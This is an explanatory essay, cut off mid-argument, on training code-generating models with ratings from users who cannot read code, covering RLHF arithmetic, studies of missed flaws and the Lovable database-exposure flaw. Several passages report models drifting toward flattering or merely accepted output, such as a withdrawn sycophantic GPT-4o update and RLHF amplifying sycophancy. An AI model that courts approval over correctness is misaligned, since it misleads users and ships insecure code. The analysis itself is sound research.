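# Users who cannot judge code as a source of feedback for training code-generating models

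## How users' reactions to code become a training signal

Code-generating models are large language models that write programs from instructions in ordinary language. They first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of existing writing and code. Developers then train them further on judgements of their output, including some judgements from users. Many of these users have no programming training. They can try a program once and see whether it seems to work, but they cannot read the code to judge whether it is correct in untested cases, secure against intruders or easy to change later.

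In a hypothetical case, the owner of a repair shop asks a model for a web page where customers can book a time, and she gets two versions. The first lets only the owner open the list of customers' names, phone numbers and appointments. The second has a tidier calendar and a friendly confirmation message, but anyone who types the address of the page with that list can read all of it. The owner makes a test booking in each version and sees it appear in the calendar. She has no reason to try opening the list as a stranger would, so the only difference she notices is that the second version looks nicer.

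### From a rating to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgements, score highly. It begins with raters, meaning anyone whose judgement the developer records, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. In the classic setup, the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

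Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a number. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its numbers predict the raters' choices. A common formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose that 70 of 100 shop owners choose the prettier, defective booking page. The best-fitting scores then put the defective page ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This gap reflects how often the owners chose the page, but not their reasons. A real reward model must also score code that nobody has rated, so it learns which features of a program tend to go with approval.

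Only then does the code-generating model itself change. It writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which makes the quantity they maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

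Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage, so no person has to look at the answers, and a mistake it learned from the raters now affects requests they never saw.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used users' reactions to train a version of its Llama 3 model. For roughly 10,000 steps, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the team trained the model on that answer. The team trained two of its reward models, for helpfulness and for safety, on paired comparisons by expert annotators. It trained a third on the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot had attached to the chatbot's replies.

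### Choices, thumbs and traces

Feedback on code comes in several forms, and the shop owner's test would give a different result in each. If she sees the two pages side by side, she makes a pairwise choice, probably for the nicer page. In everyday use she sees only one page, and she may press thumbs up when the booking goes through. She might well do that for either version, in which case the rating favours neither. She may also give no rating, put the page online and ask for a different shade of blue. Such actions are behavioural traces. A tool can record that a user accepted, edited or discarded a suggestion, or came back the next day, and a developer can treat any of these as a sign of approval or of its absence.

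Deliberate reactions are scarce. Han and colleagues found a heart on about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages. They built a training set of one million examples, raised the share of replies with a heart to 10 percent, and labelled the rest as zero. A satisfied user who pressed nothing therefore counted the same as an annoyed one. Users leave traces without extra effort, so traces accumulate faster, but their meaning is less certain. A user who deletes a function may have found a fault in it or may no longer want it.

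The Meta team preferred hearts to thumbs up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning. When a new user's heart ratio on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs up. Choosing a signal this way favors answers that satisfy users, which can include wrong answers. The team relied on separate helpfulness and safety models to keep other qualities from declining.

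The signal worked, as measured by hearts from users. Across ten versions of the chatbot's model, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. When the team trained with weights of 0.1 for the user signal, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, hearts rose by 9.7 percent. Raising the user signal's weight to 0.3 increased hearts by 28 percent, but the helpfulness score fell more than at the lower weight. Users' reactions can clearly steer a large model, as OpenAI also learned from a flattering update of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. The evidence for code is indirect, because the hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

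### User feedback and annotator feedback

Developers pay annotators to evaluate outputs, usually under written guidelines, while users give feedback as they use the product for their own purposes. Han and colleagues argue for user feedback because annotators' priorities often differ from the public's, and the argument has some merit. The shop owner knows that a repair takes forty minutes and that she closes on Mondays, which an annotator does not know. She also has a stake in the result because her business will depend on the page. Her reactions cost the developer almost nothing, and a popular product collects many reactions like hers.

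Knowledge of this kind seems to help people get what they want from a model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. When the user appeared to be a novice at the task, sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Expertise meant command of the task, which an accountant can have without knowing the programming language. The figures need some caution because a model rated both expertise and success from transcripts, and it counted a user's stated satisfaction as one kind of proof of success.

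The shop owner has no duty to check the records page, and nobody asked her to open it from another computer. She gave a thumbs-up because she was pleased, on the day she tried the page, before any stranger could have found the list. By contrast, a developer can give an annotator an hour, a checklist and a second reader, and can drop annotators whose work is poor.

Paid annotators and ordinary users can both include non-programmers, novices (people with some training but little practice) and experts (people who write or review code professionally, as many ordinary users do). A rating from either group can therefore differ from the code's true quality, meaning what careful, untimed expert examination or complete testing would find.

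### Vibe coding

The shop owner's way of working is called vibe coding. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, defines it as building an application by telling a language model what to build, trying out the result and asking for changes, without looking at any of the code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and experienced programmer, coined the term in February 2025. He wrote that he always pressed "Accept All" and had stopped reading the changes. A tool that collects behavioural traces and treats acceptance as approval would record his clicks as approval of code he had not read.

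The entry reserves "vibe coding" for people who ignore the code, and uses "agentic programming" for programmers who let a model write everything but still review it. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) use a slightly broader definition that allows minimal review, and they include professionals as well as people who cannot program. They collected 518 accounts from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources, and found that many vibe coders skip testing or rely on the model to check the code. People who write about their habits online are not a representative sample, so the review documents the behaviour without measuring how common it is.

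Vibe coding was still a minority habit among professionals in mid-2025. Engadget's *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?* reports that 72 percent of respondents to that year's developer survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow said vibe coding was not part of their work, and another 5 percent rejected it emphatically. The survey is now more than a year old, and the tools have changed a good deal since.

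Faults like the one in the booking page are to be expected from this way of working. *Vibe Coding* describes security as perhaps the most serious risk, and warns that applications built this way can often expose sensitive information and that users may not notice errors.

### Who the users are, and whose data companies train on

Estimates of how many users are non-programmers vary with the tool and how users are counted. The Swedish company Lovable makes a product that builds applications from a chat, and its *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the people building on the product describe their roles as non-technical. Nobody has independently audited the company's data, as The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* points out. A non-technical role is also an imperfect guide to skill, since a salesperson may have studied programming.

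Zapier, a maker of workflow-automation software, surveyed about 800 US employees who had built or deployed tools with AI coding apps. Of those shipping software, 34 percent had no formal programming background. More than half of that group built tools for customers or the general public, so a missing access check could affect people outside the company.

Tools that started out among professionals are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, has more than 5 million weekly users. Developers are the largest group, while "knowledge workers" make up about 20 percent and are growing more than three times as fast. OpenAI has also reported that the number of non-developers among its individual Codex users rose 137-fold after August 2025.

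These labels reflect what users ask for, not whether they can program. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated classifier to label each Codex request, then gave each user their most frequent label from the previous 30 days. Someone who mostly asks for software is a "developer", so the shop owner with her booking page would count as one, while a professional programmer who spent the month using Codex to draft reports would not. If the 20 percent figure rests on the same labels, it doesn't show how many people can read the code they asked for.

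In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic instructed its classifier not to treat coding as evidence that a user codes for a living. The classifier could infer an occupation in about 70 percent of sessions. Computer and mathematical occupations, which include most software jobs, were the largest group, followed by business and finance.

None of these figures concerns training data. A company may serve millions of non-programmers without training on their reactions, so its data policy matters as much as its audience. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, has trained its models on how Free, Pro and Pro+ users interact with its Copilot coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data it may collect include prompts, outputs that users accepted or modified, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026)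 exempts enterprise and organisation accounts and the stored contents of private repositories, but snippets that Copilot processes while someone works in a private repository can still enter the data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains on its users' behaviour.

Exempting business accounts probably removes many professionals from GitHub's pool and leaves a larger share of hobbyists and people like the shop owner, though GitHub's announcement gives no breakdown. GitHub also does not say there whether it uses the ratings to train a reward model or trains the model to imitate accepted code. It does describe an earlier round of training on interactions by Microsoft employees, and the one concrete gain it cites is a higher acceptance rate in several programming languages. Because acceptance is itself a user reaction, a model can raise that rate by writing better code or by writing code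 that people are more willing to accept, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two.

No known figure shows what share of the ratings in any laboratory's training data comes from non-programmers. Usage statistics cannot substitute for this figure, because users differ in how often they react, some opt out, and developers may filter or reweight the remaining data.

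## What people can and cannot tell about code they cannot read

A non-programmer's rating is more useful for some properties of code than for others. The repair-shop owner's single thumbs-up for the booking page covers its looks, its handling of a test booking, and the open customer list, which she never noticed. The table below lists the properties, what would reveal a fault in each, and who can usually judge it.

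| Property | What would reveal a fault | Who can usually judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the user's purpose | Using the program for the real job | The user, often better than an expert |
| Appearance and ease of use | Looking and clicking | The user |
| Correctness on ordinary inputs | Running everyday cases | The user, if she knows the right result |
| Correctness on rare inputs | Trying odd cases on purpose, or reading the code | Someone who knows which cases to try |
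| Security | Acting as an intruder, or reading the code and settings | An expert with enough time |
| Maintainability | Reading the code, or trying to change it later | An expert, or whoever has to change it |
| Running cost | Heavy use, or reading the code | An expert, or whoever pays the bill |

The user is strongest in the top two rows, where she can judge things an outside expert cannot, such as whether the shop's older customers will find the button. Correctness on ordinary inputs is a mixed case, because running a program helps only a person who recognises the right result. The shop owner can check that a booking for Tuesday at three appears at that time in the calendar, but if she had asked for a sales forecast, she would have had trouble telling a wrong number from a right one.

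Rare inputs are harder to think of than to test. Two customers may try to book the same slot within a second of each other, or someone may book for the night when the clocks change. The owner could test either case in a few minutes, but people mostly learn to think of such cases by seeing programs fail.

Poor maintainability and high running costs usually show up late. A calendar page that fetches every past appointment each time it opens runs well with twenty bookings but badly with twenty thousand. The owner may find out from a slow page or a large bill, long after she gave her rating.

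### What running the program adds

Reading two long programs side by side tells most people very little. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform that runs both programs before anyone votes. Two anonymous models answer the same request, and the platform shows the results together once both have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage. Users can click through the programs, type into them and edit the code, then vote for one, a tie or "both bad". In five months the platform collected more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses. The team kept 4,731 votes after dropping conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran.

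To check the votes, the team asked two experts with more than five years of programming experience to judge 470 of the comparisons again without knowing the original votes. The experts ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4 percent of cases and the other in 86.0 percent. The two experts agreed with each other in 83.2 percent, so the original voters matched an expert about as well as the experts matched each other.

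This result is good for the voters, but it is weaker evidence about non-programmers than it seems. The team advertised the platform in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise, 12 of whom had at least three years' experience with Python. It knew little about the other voters. The experts also judged the programs by running them and clicking through them, much as the voters did, so two experts could try both versions of the booking page, agree with the owner that the second is nicer, and miss the open customer list as she did.

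The team also did not test whether people vote more reliably when they see the code run, since it had no group of people voting on the text alone. It made that comparison with AI judges instead, asking fifteen models to predict the human votes, first from the conversations alone and then with screenshots and logs from the running programs. Thirteen did better with the added material. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6 to 63.8 percent, although InternVL3-78B's fell from 57.3 to 46.8 percent. The human voters had seen the programs run, so a judge with access to the same screens should predict their votes more easily whether or not those votes are right. Seeing code run plausibly still helps people judge it, because a page that fails to load is obvious on a screen and easy to miss in the source.

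The time people spend using a program also limits what they can find. Zhuo and colleagues recorded users' clicks and keystrokes in 5,557 sessions with running programs. Of those sessions, 72 percent lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5 percent lasted more than two minutes. In one session, a user who had asked for an event planner entered a date, a video link and a placeholder name to see whether the form worked, then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. Half a minute is enough to judge whether a form works and looks pleasant, but few people will test rare inputs or try to breach its security in that time.

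### The Lovable flaw

A flaw like the shop owner's open customer list occurred in real applications built with Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) dates its discovery to March 20, 2025. CVE-2025-48757 is the flaw's number in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

An application made with Lovable runs mostly in the visitor's browser and keeps its data in an outside database. The browser needs a key to query the database, and anyone who opens the page can copy that key. The database itself must therefore restrict access, using rules called row-level security policies that set which rows of a table each person may read or change. For example, a policy might let customers read only their own appointments. Palmer found that applications built with Lovable often lacked secure policies, so an attacker could bypass the application's screens and request other people's data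 directly from the database. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the accompanying technical entry, adds that in some projects an attacker could also write to the database with little extra effort.

The person who built the application would have seen nothing wrong. Its screens request only the data they are supposed to show, so she can log in, add a record and find it in the right place. A login page may even reassure her, although an attacker who goes straight to the database bypasses it. To notice the flaw, she would have to know that the database accepts requests from outside the application, and then send one.

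*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. *PT-2025-23236*, a database entry by the security company Positive Technologies, reports more than 170 exposed applications, with 303 insecure endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests). It also lists an incident that exposed 18,697 student records because an authentication check was reversed. These counts come from a secondary source and cover only cases that somebody looked for.

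Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, and its position, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record, is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* blames the platform for insecure default settings and for failing to check the policies, and reports that variants of the problem keep appearing. Pluto Security is a security vendor, so it has an interest in such warnings. Lovable's position leaves data protection to its customers, most of whom, by the company's own count, have non-technical roles. The vulnerability records contain no user ratings, but it is fairly safe to infer that these makers would have approved of their applications, because the flaw changed nothing they could see.

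### Judging an explanation instead of the code

Users who cannot read code can still read a plain-language description of it, which most chatbots will provide. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people find mistakes this way. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, had university degrees and used marketing data at least monthly. None had professional experience in programming or data science.

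The participants worked through eight tasks based on 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. For each task, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran an analysis, then explained its methods and results. The researchers corrected the explanations where necessary so that they described the code accurately and in accessible terms, but did not show participants the code. Every analysis had at least one flaw that the researchers had identified beforehand.

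Virk and Liu also tried to rule out carelessness and misplaced trust. A highlighted note in each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

Even so, the participants did not detect any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and all ten people missed some that the researchers classed as safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to a poor business decision if unnoticed. In one task, the AI had to find the settings for price, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales. It considered only values within the company's historical range, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than before. Nobody noticed this, although doing so requires no knowledge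 of statistics.

About 72 percent of the flaws the participants found involved technical content, and some of their objections were sensible. One chief marketing officer, for example, complained that there was no data or illustration to support the results. Other objections rested on misunderstandings, and in several cases a participant found nothing wrong and said they were satisfied. Participants noticed explicit errors more often than omissions. Most missed that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing.

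The missed holidays complicate the top row of the table. A user may know her trade better than any programmer and still miss a mistake about it in a technical explanation. The shop owner would notice at once if her page offered appointments on Mondays, when she is closed, but she might miss the same mistake in a paragraph about how the program generates available time slots.

A second survey tested whether presentation was the problem. Eighteen new participants each judged four analyses laid out in clearly separated steps and four that also listed two alternatives for every step. The clearer layout substantially improved detection of only one flaw, a simple one in which the AI had to work out the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. With separated steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed this, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When alternatives were also listed, only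 4 of 9 did.

The alternatives had mixed effects elsewhere. On four tasks, the people who saw them found the most flaws by a wide margin, even though the alternatives did not point to those flaws. On three others, people did better without them, and two participants called the alternatives too technical or too focused on methods. Neither professional experience nor time spent explained why some people used the alternatives well and others did not.

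These samples are too small to settle much. If layout made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 about one time in seven, by Fisher's exact test. The two surveys also used different recruits and different AI responses. The evidence that people miss flaws is stronger than any evidence about layout, because people missed them across tasks and despite the warnings and the bonus.

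The study's design could have made participants perform either worse or better than ordinary users would. They could not see the code or run anything, and they were judging an imaginary company's data. A marketing manager looking at charts of her own sales might well notice more. But the researchers had made sure that the explanations were faithful and had excluded errors that appear only in the code, such as a call to a function that does not exist. Ordinary users have no such guarantee and, unlike the participants, are usually not paid to search for mistakes.

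### Doubt without checking

Non-programmers might compensate for what they cannot see by being generally suspicious of AI code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers without programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code can be well structured and that it is useful for prototypes but often flawed. Their answers did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about code quality. If anything, non-developers were slightly more inclined than the others to say that such code looks correct but hides deeper problems.

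The groups differed more in what they did about it. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the model again instead of debugging an error themselves, and to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code.

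This kind of general wariness adds almost no information to a rating. Suppose that 30 percent of the booking pages a model writes expose the customer list, a fault that doesn't show on the screen. A shop owner who distrusts AI code but never checks it approves 70 percent of the sound pages and 70 percent of the faulty ones. Her false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that she accepts as right, is then 70 percent. Of the pages she approves, 30 percent have the fault, the same share as among all the pages.

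A second owner tries to open the list from another computer, which reveals the fault in 60 percent of the faulty pages. She rejects those and approves 90 percent of the rest, so she approves 36 percent of the faulty pages and 90 percent of the sound ones. The share of faulty pages among those she approves is

(0.3 × 0.36) / (0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.15

Her thumbs-up halves the risk because it depends on something she learned about that particular page. The first owner's doubt applies equally to every page. It has no effect on a pairwise choice, because it lowers both versions' scores by the same amount and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them.

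The survey only partly supports this picture, because it relied on self-reports. Professionals may exaggerate how often they check, and a non-developer who says she tests her code carefully may mean she clicked through the application. The groups did not differ significantly on five of the seven questions about quality assurance. In every group, the typical respondent agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works.

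Experience also seems to predict whether people check code better than the group they belong to. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they programmed without it, group membership no longer predicted how often they checked, but time spent programming without vibe coding did. Each step up that scale went with 15 percent higher odds of checking more often, with a plausible range of 1 to 31 percent. A developer judging whether a rater is likely to have checked the code may therefore learn more from the rater's coding habits than from a job title.

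### Trained programmers miss faults too

Two older studies suggest that learning to program is not enough to solve these problems. Both used AI systems that later models have long surpassed, so the systems' error rates are out of date, but the findings about how people judge code may hold up better.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 47 people, mostly students, were given programming tasks with security pitfalls. All of them had passed a short test of reading code. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model, and 14 worked without one. The group with the assistant produced secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks analysed. In a task that involved adding a student to a database, 36 percent of that group wrote code that would let an attacker insert their own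 commands, compared with 7 percent of the other group.

On every task, the people with the assistant still considered their answers more secure, on average, than the people without it did. Among those with the assistant, the ones who had written insecure code tended to trust it more than the ones who had written secure code. One participant received working but insecure code for signing a message, added a missing library, wrote tests that checked whether the function worked but not whether it was secure, and submitted it when the tests passed.

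The evidence for the harm is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and controlled for experience, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites two milder results. In an experiment on C code, an assistant led to only 10 percent more security bugs, and in a 2023 replication, the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37 to 27 percent. It remains unclear whether overconfidence is worse among people with less experience. Fawzy and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no study had measured this directly.

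The other study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), compared 517 of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with the accepted human answers on Stack Overflow, and found incorrect information in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers. Twelve people with programming backgrounds then judged pairs of answers, one by ChatGPT and one by a person, without being told which was which. They had 20 minutes, got through about five questions on average, and could run the code and search the web. They preferred ChatGPT's answer only 35 percent of the time, but they overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39 percent of the time.

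A study of twelve people recruited by word of mouth cannot establish a general rate, and a current model would make fewer of these mistakes. Still, in the 2026 survey the typical respondent in all three groups agreed that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when run. The types of error in the older study help explain why people miss them. Only 2 percent of the faults in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, which normally stop a program from running, while 48 percent were logic errors, which can let a program run smoothly and produce a wrong result.

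## Random error, shared bias and unseen properties

Researchers who train models on preferences usually call mistaken ratings "noisy". *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses the word for any preference that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's judgement. It cites findings that 19 to 37 percent of crowd workers' preferences are noisy in this sense. This definition includes systematic errors as well as random ones. For example, one shop owner may click the wrong button, while another chooses the defective booking page because it is prettier. Both ratings are noisy, but collecting more ratings cancels out only the misclicks, not a shared preference for prettier pages.

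Random error is a mistake unrelated to the code's features, such as a misclick or a guess. Over many ratings, such mistakes favour each version about equally and cancel out. Shared bias occurs when many raters err in the same direction because they respond to the same visible feature, such as a tidier calendar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common examples from chatbots: raters tend to prefer longer answers and fluent wrong ones. An unseen property is a feature that the rater cannot perceive, such as a missing access check, and therefore neither rewards nor punishes. Shared bias and unseen properties often occur together. The owner votes based on the calendar because she doesn't know about the open customer list.

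### From a share of votes to a trained model

The Bradley–Terry model has a simpler form in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A to B equals the difference in reward:

ln(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = r(A) − r(B)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. With enough votes on the two booking pages, the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of the pooled vote.

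With a KL penalty of strength β, the exact optimum of RLHF is

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is any output and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, imagine moving a little probability from one output to another. At the optimum, no such move can improve the result, so the value of a little extra probability, r(y) − β ln(new/old) − β, must be the same for every output. Solving for the new probability gives the formula. When there are only two outputs, Z cancels and the two formulas combine:

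new odds = old odds × (odds in the vote)^(1/β)

If β is 0.2, training raises the odds in the vote to the fifth power, which turns a modest majority into a lopsided one.

### The booking page in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Experts make up 10 percent of the raters and choose the sound version of the booking page 90 percent of the time. The starting model produces the sound and defective versions equally often, and β is 0.2.

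Suppose that the other 90 percent of raters vote at random, perhaps because the two versions look the same to them. The share of votes for the sound version is then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

The odds in the vote are 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17, and their fifth power is about 2.23. The trained model therefore improves, producing the sound version about 69 percent of the time, even though nine tenths of the raters contributed no information.

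Now suppose that the others favour the better-looking version, which is the defective one, and choose the sound version only 30 percent of the time:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

The odds are 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. Their fifth power is about 0.056, so the trained model produces the defective version about 95 percent of the time. The experts' votes are the same in both cases.

If a share q of the raters has this bias and the rest are experts, the sound version gets 0.9 − 0.6q of the votes. That falls below half once q exceeds two thirds, and training then favors the defective version. When experts are as rare as in the example, a much weaker bias is enough. The sound version then gets a minority of the votes if the other raters choose it less than about 46 percent of the time. Giving the experts' votes more weight could reverse the result.

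Collecting more ratings doesn't help. The table shows the chance that the sound version wins a majority if every vote is independent.

| Number of votes | Others vote at random | Others favour the better-looking version |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 61% | 17% |
| 101 | 79% | 0.2% |
| 1,001 | over 99% | practically zero |

If users share a bias against the sound version of the code, it can still win a small sample by luck, but a thousand votes can leave the developer almost certain of the wrong answer.

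The value of β affects how far the model moves but not the direction. At β = 1, the model would reproduce the vote and write the defective version 64 percent of the time. At β = 0.5, it would do so 76 percent of the time. These percentages apply at the optimum, which real training only approximates.

### What experiments with noisy labels have tested

Random error in preference labels does little harm to reward models. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, took four public preference datasets and swapped the chosen and rejected answers at random. The accuracy of the resulting reward models held up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were flipped. At 30 percent, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and the data. Their predicted probabilities moved closer to one half, but they rarely changed which answer they scored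 higher.

This is what the arithmetic predicts. If a developer flips a share p of the votes at random, an option that used to win a share v of them now wins

0.5 + (1 − 2p)(v − 0.5)

A 90 percent majority shrinks to 66 percent when p is 0.3, but it remains a majority for any p below one half.

Gao and colleagues measured how errors in preferences affect the trained model. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted them by controlled amounts, and used them to train a smaller language model to summarise text and hold conversations. Even with 45 percent of the preferences wrong, the trained model beat its starting version more than half the time. Performance fell steeply above 40 percent error, where ten more points of error could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points, and at 50 percent training made the model worse. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help.

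Gao and colleagues also compared three types of noise and concluded that the rate of error matters and the type does not. One simulated rater flipped labels at a fixed rate, another made more mistakes when the two answers were close in quality, and the third added a random amount to each answer's score. None of them consistently favoured a visible feature, so the conclusion covers only random error. The paper cites 19 to 37 percent of crowd workers' preferences as noisy, and that noise may well include shared bias, whose effect the experiment did not test.

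Other tests of noise have a similar limit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, and its model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 0.804 with 25 percent random labels to 0.722 with 75 percent. With all labels random, the score was 0.532, about the same as guessing. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test that is more realistic for non-programmers, in which labels are flipped depending on the length of the answers, creating a bias towards short ones.

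Random error still does harm. If only the experts in the booking example had voted, the model would have produced the sound version almost every time. With the random votes included, it did so 69 percent of the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that human raters mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. These errors made little difference in most of the video games, but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), adding more noisy preferences even appeared to make performance worse. The learned reward matched the true one on behaviour like that seen in training, but failed on the behaviour the trained system went on to produce.

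Some methods try to identify wrong labels and discount them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers and prove that their method can recover the underlying reward. The proof requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the number of ratings, so that their share shrinks towards zero. If 70 of every 100 shop owners choose the defective page, the share of wrong labels stays at 70% as more of them vote, and the experts' correct labels would look like the outliers.

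### A bias that raters share

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted a known bias in a set of preferences to see how much of it a model would learn. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender (woman or man) and a race (Black or white). Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the answers. Their average bias towards women's names and Black-coded names was strong enough for the favoured names to win about 73 percent of votes between otherwise equal answers.

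The starting models used each group of names about equally often. Ferrara and colleagues trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the annotators' choices without a separate reward model but has the same optimum as RLHF. After training, the models gave the favoured names a probability of 0.96 to 0.99. A third of the annotators tended to prefer the other group of race-coded names, but they were too few to stop the models from adopting the majority's bias.

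The team found a milder effect with 227 real annotators, who preferred substantially longer answers by a similar margin. After training, one small model's answers grew from about 289 to 385 tokens (word fragments). Some of that growth may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better. The annotators favoured formatting such as headings and lists just as strongly, but training barely changed how often the models used it, so a bias in the votes does not always change the output much. Neither experiment involved people judging programs.

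Ferrara and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from votes alone how much of a preference is bias if every rater shares that bias. Suppose every rater overvalues a tidy calendar by the same amount. Their votes would be exactly the same if they were unbiased and the calendar were a real improvement. Votes contain information only about how raters' biases differ, so separating the calendar's real value from its appeal requires information from elsewhere. The paper's method can remove much of a shared bias, but only after someone names the feature and decides how much influence it should have.

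### Why an unseen property gets no protection

If no rater can see whether a page has an access check, the check adds nothing to the reward. Two versions of a page that differ only in the check get the same score, so training multiplies their odds by exp(0), which is 1, and leaves them unchanged. A model that starts out exposing the customer list in 30 percent of its pages will still do so after training.

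That changes as soon as leaving out the check brings a visible benefit. Suppose that a page without it spares the owner a login, and that 55 of 100 raters prefer the quicker page. With β at 0.2, the odds of a faulty page become

(30/70) × (55/45)^5 ≈ 1.17

A preference that most people would hardly notice in themselves raises the share of faulty pages from 30 to 54 percent. Any visible gain would also raise the share, since no loss of reward offsets it. The effect reverses if pages with access checks happen to look better, because training on looks will then make the checks more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) expresses the general condition as a covariance between the feature and the reward.

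*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a harsher result for a system that optimises without such a penalty. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes, but the system's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the system could still lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

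The theorem assumes that every attribute competes with the others, but an access check may take only a few lines of code. The KL penalty also keeps the model from moving as far as the theorem allows. The result fits best when attributes do compete, such as when a coding model must divide a limited number of steps between polishing the page and testing rare inputs.

### Can a large number of users correct one another?

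A popular product collects ratings from millions of people, and it seems unlikely that they would all be wrong together. The argument behind this hope has four premises:

1. One version really is better, and the raters are trying to choose it.
2. Each rater is more likely to choose the better version than the worse one.
3. The raters make their mistakes independently.
4. There are many raters, and training follows the majority.

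If all four conditions hold, the majority is almost certain to be right. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. In the random-vote column of the table, for example, the pooled vote favours the sound version by 54 to 46.

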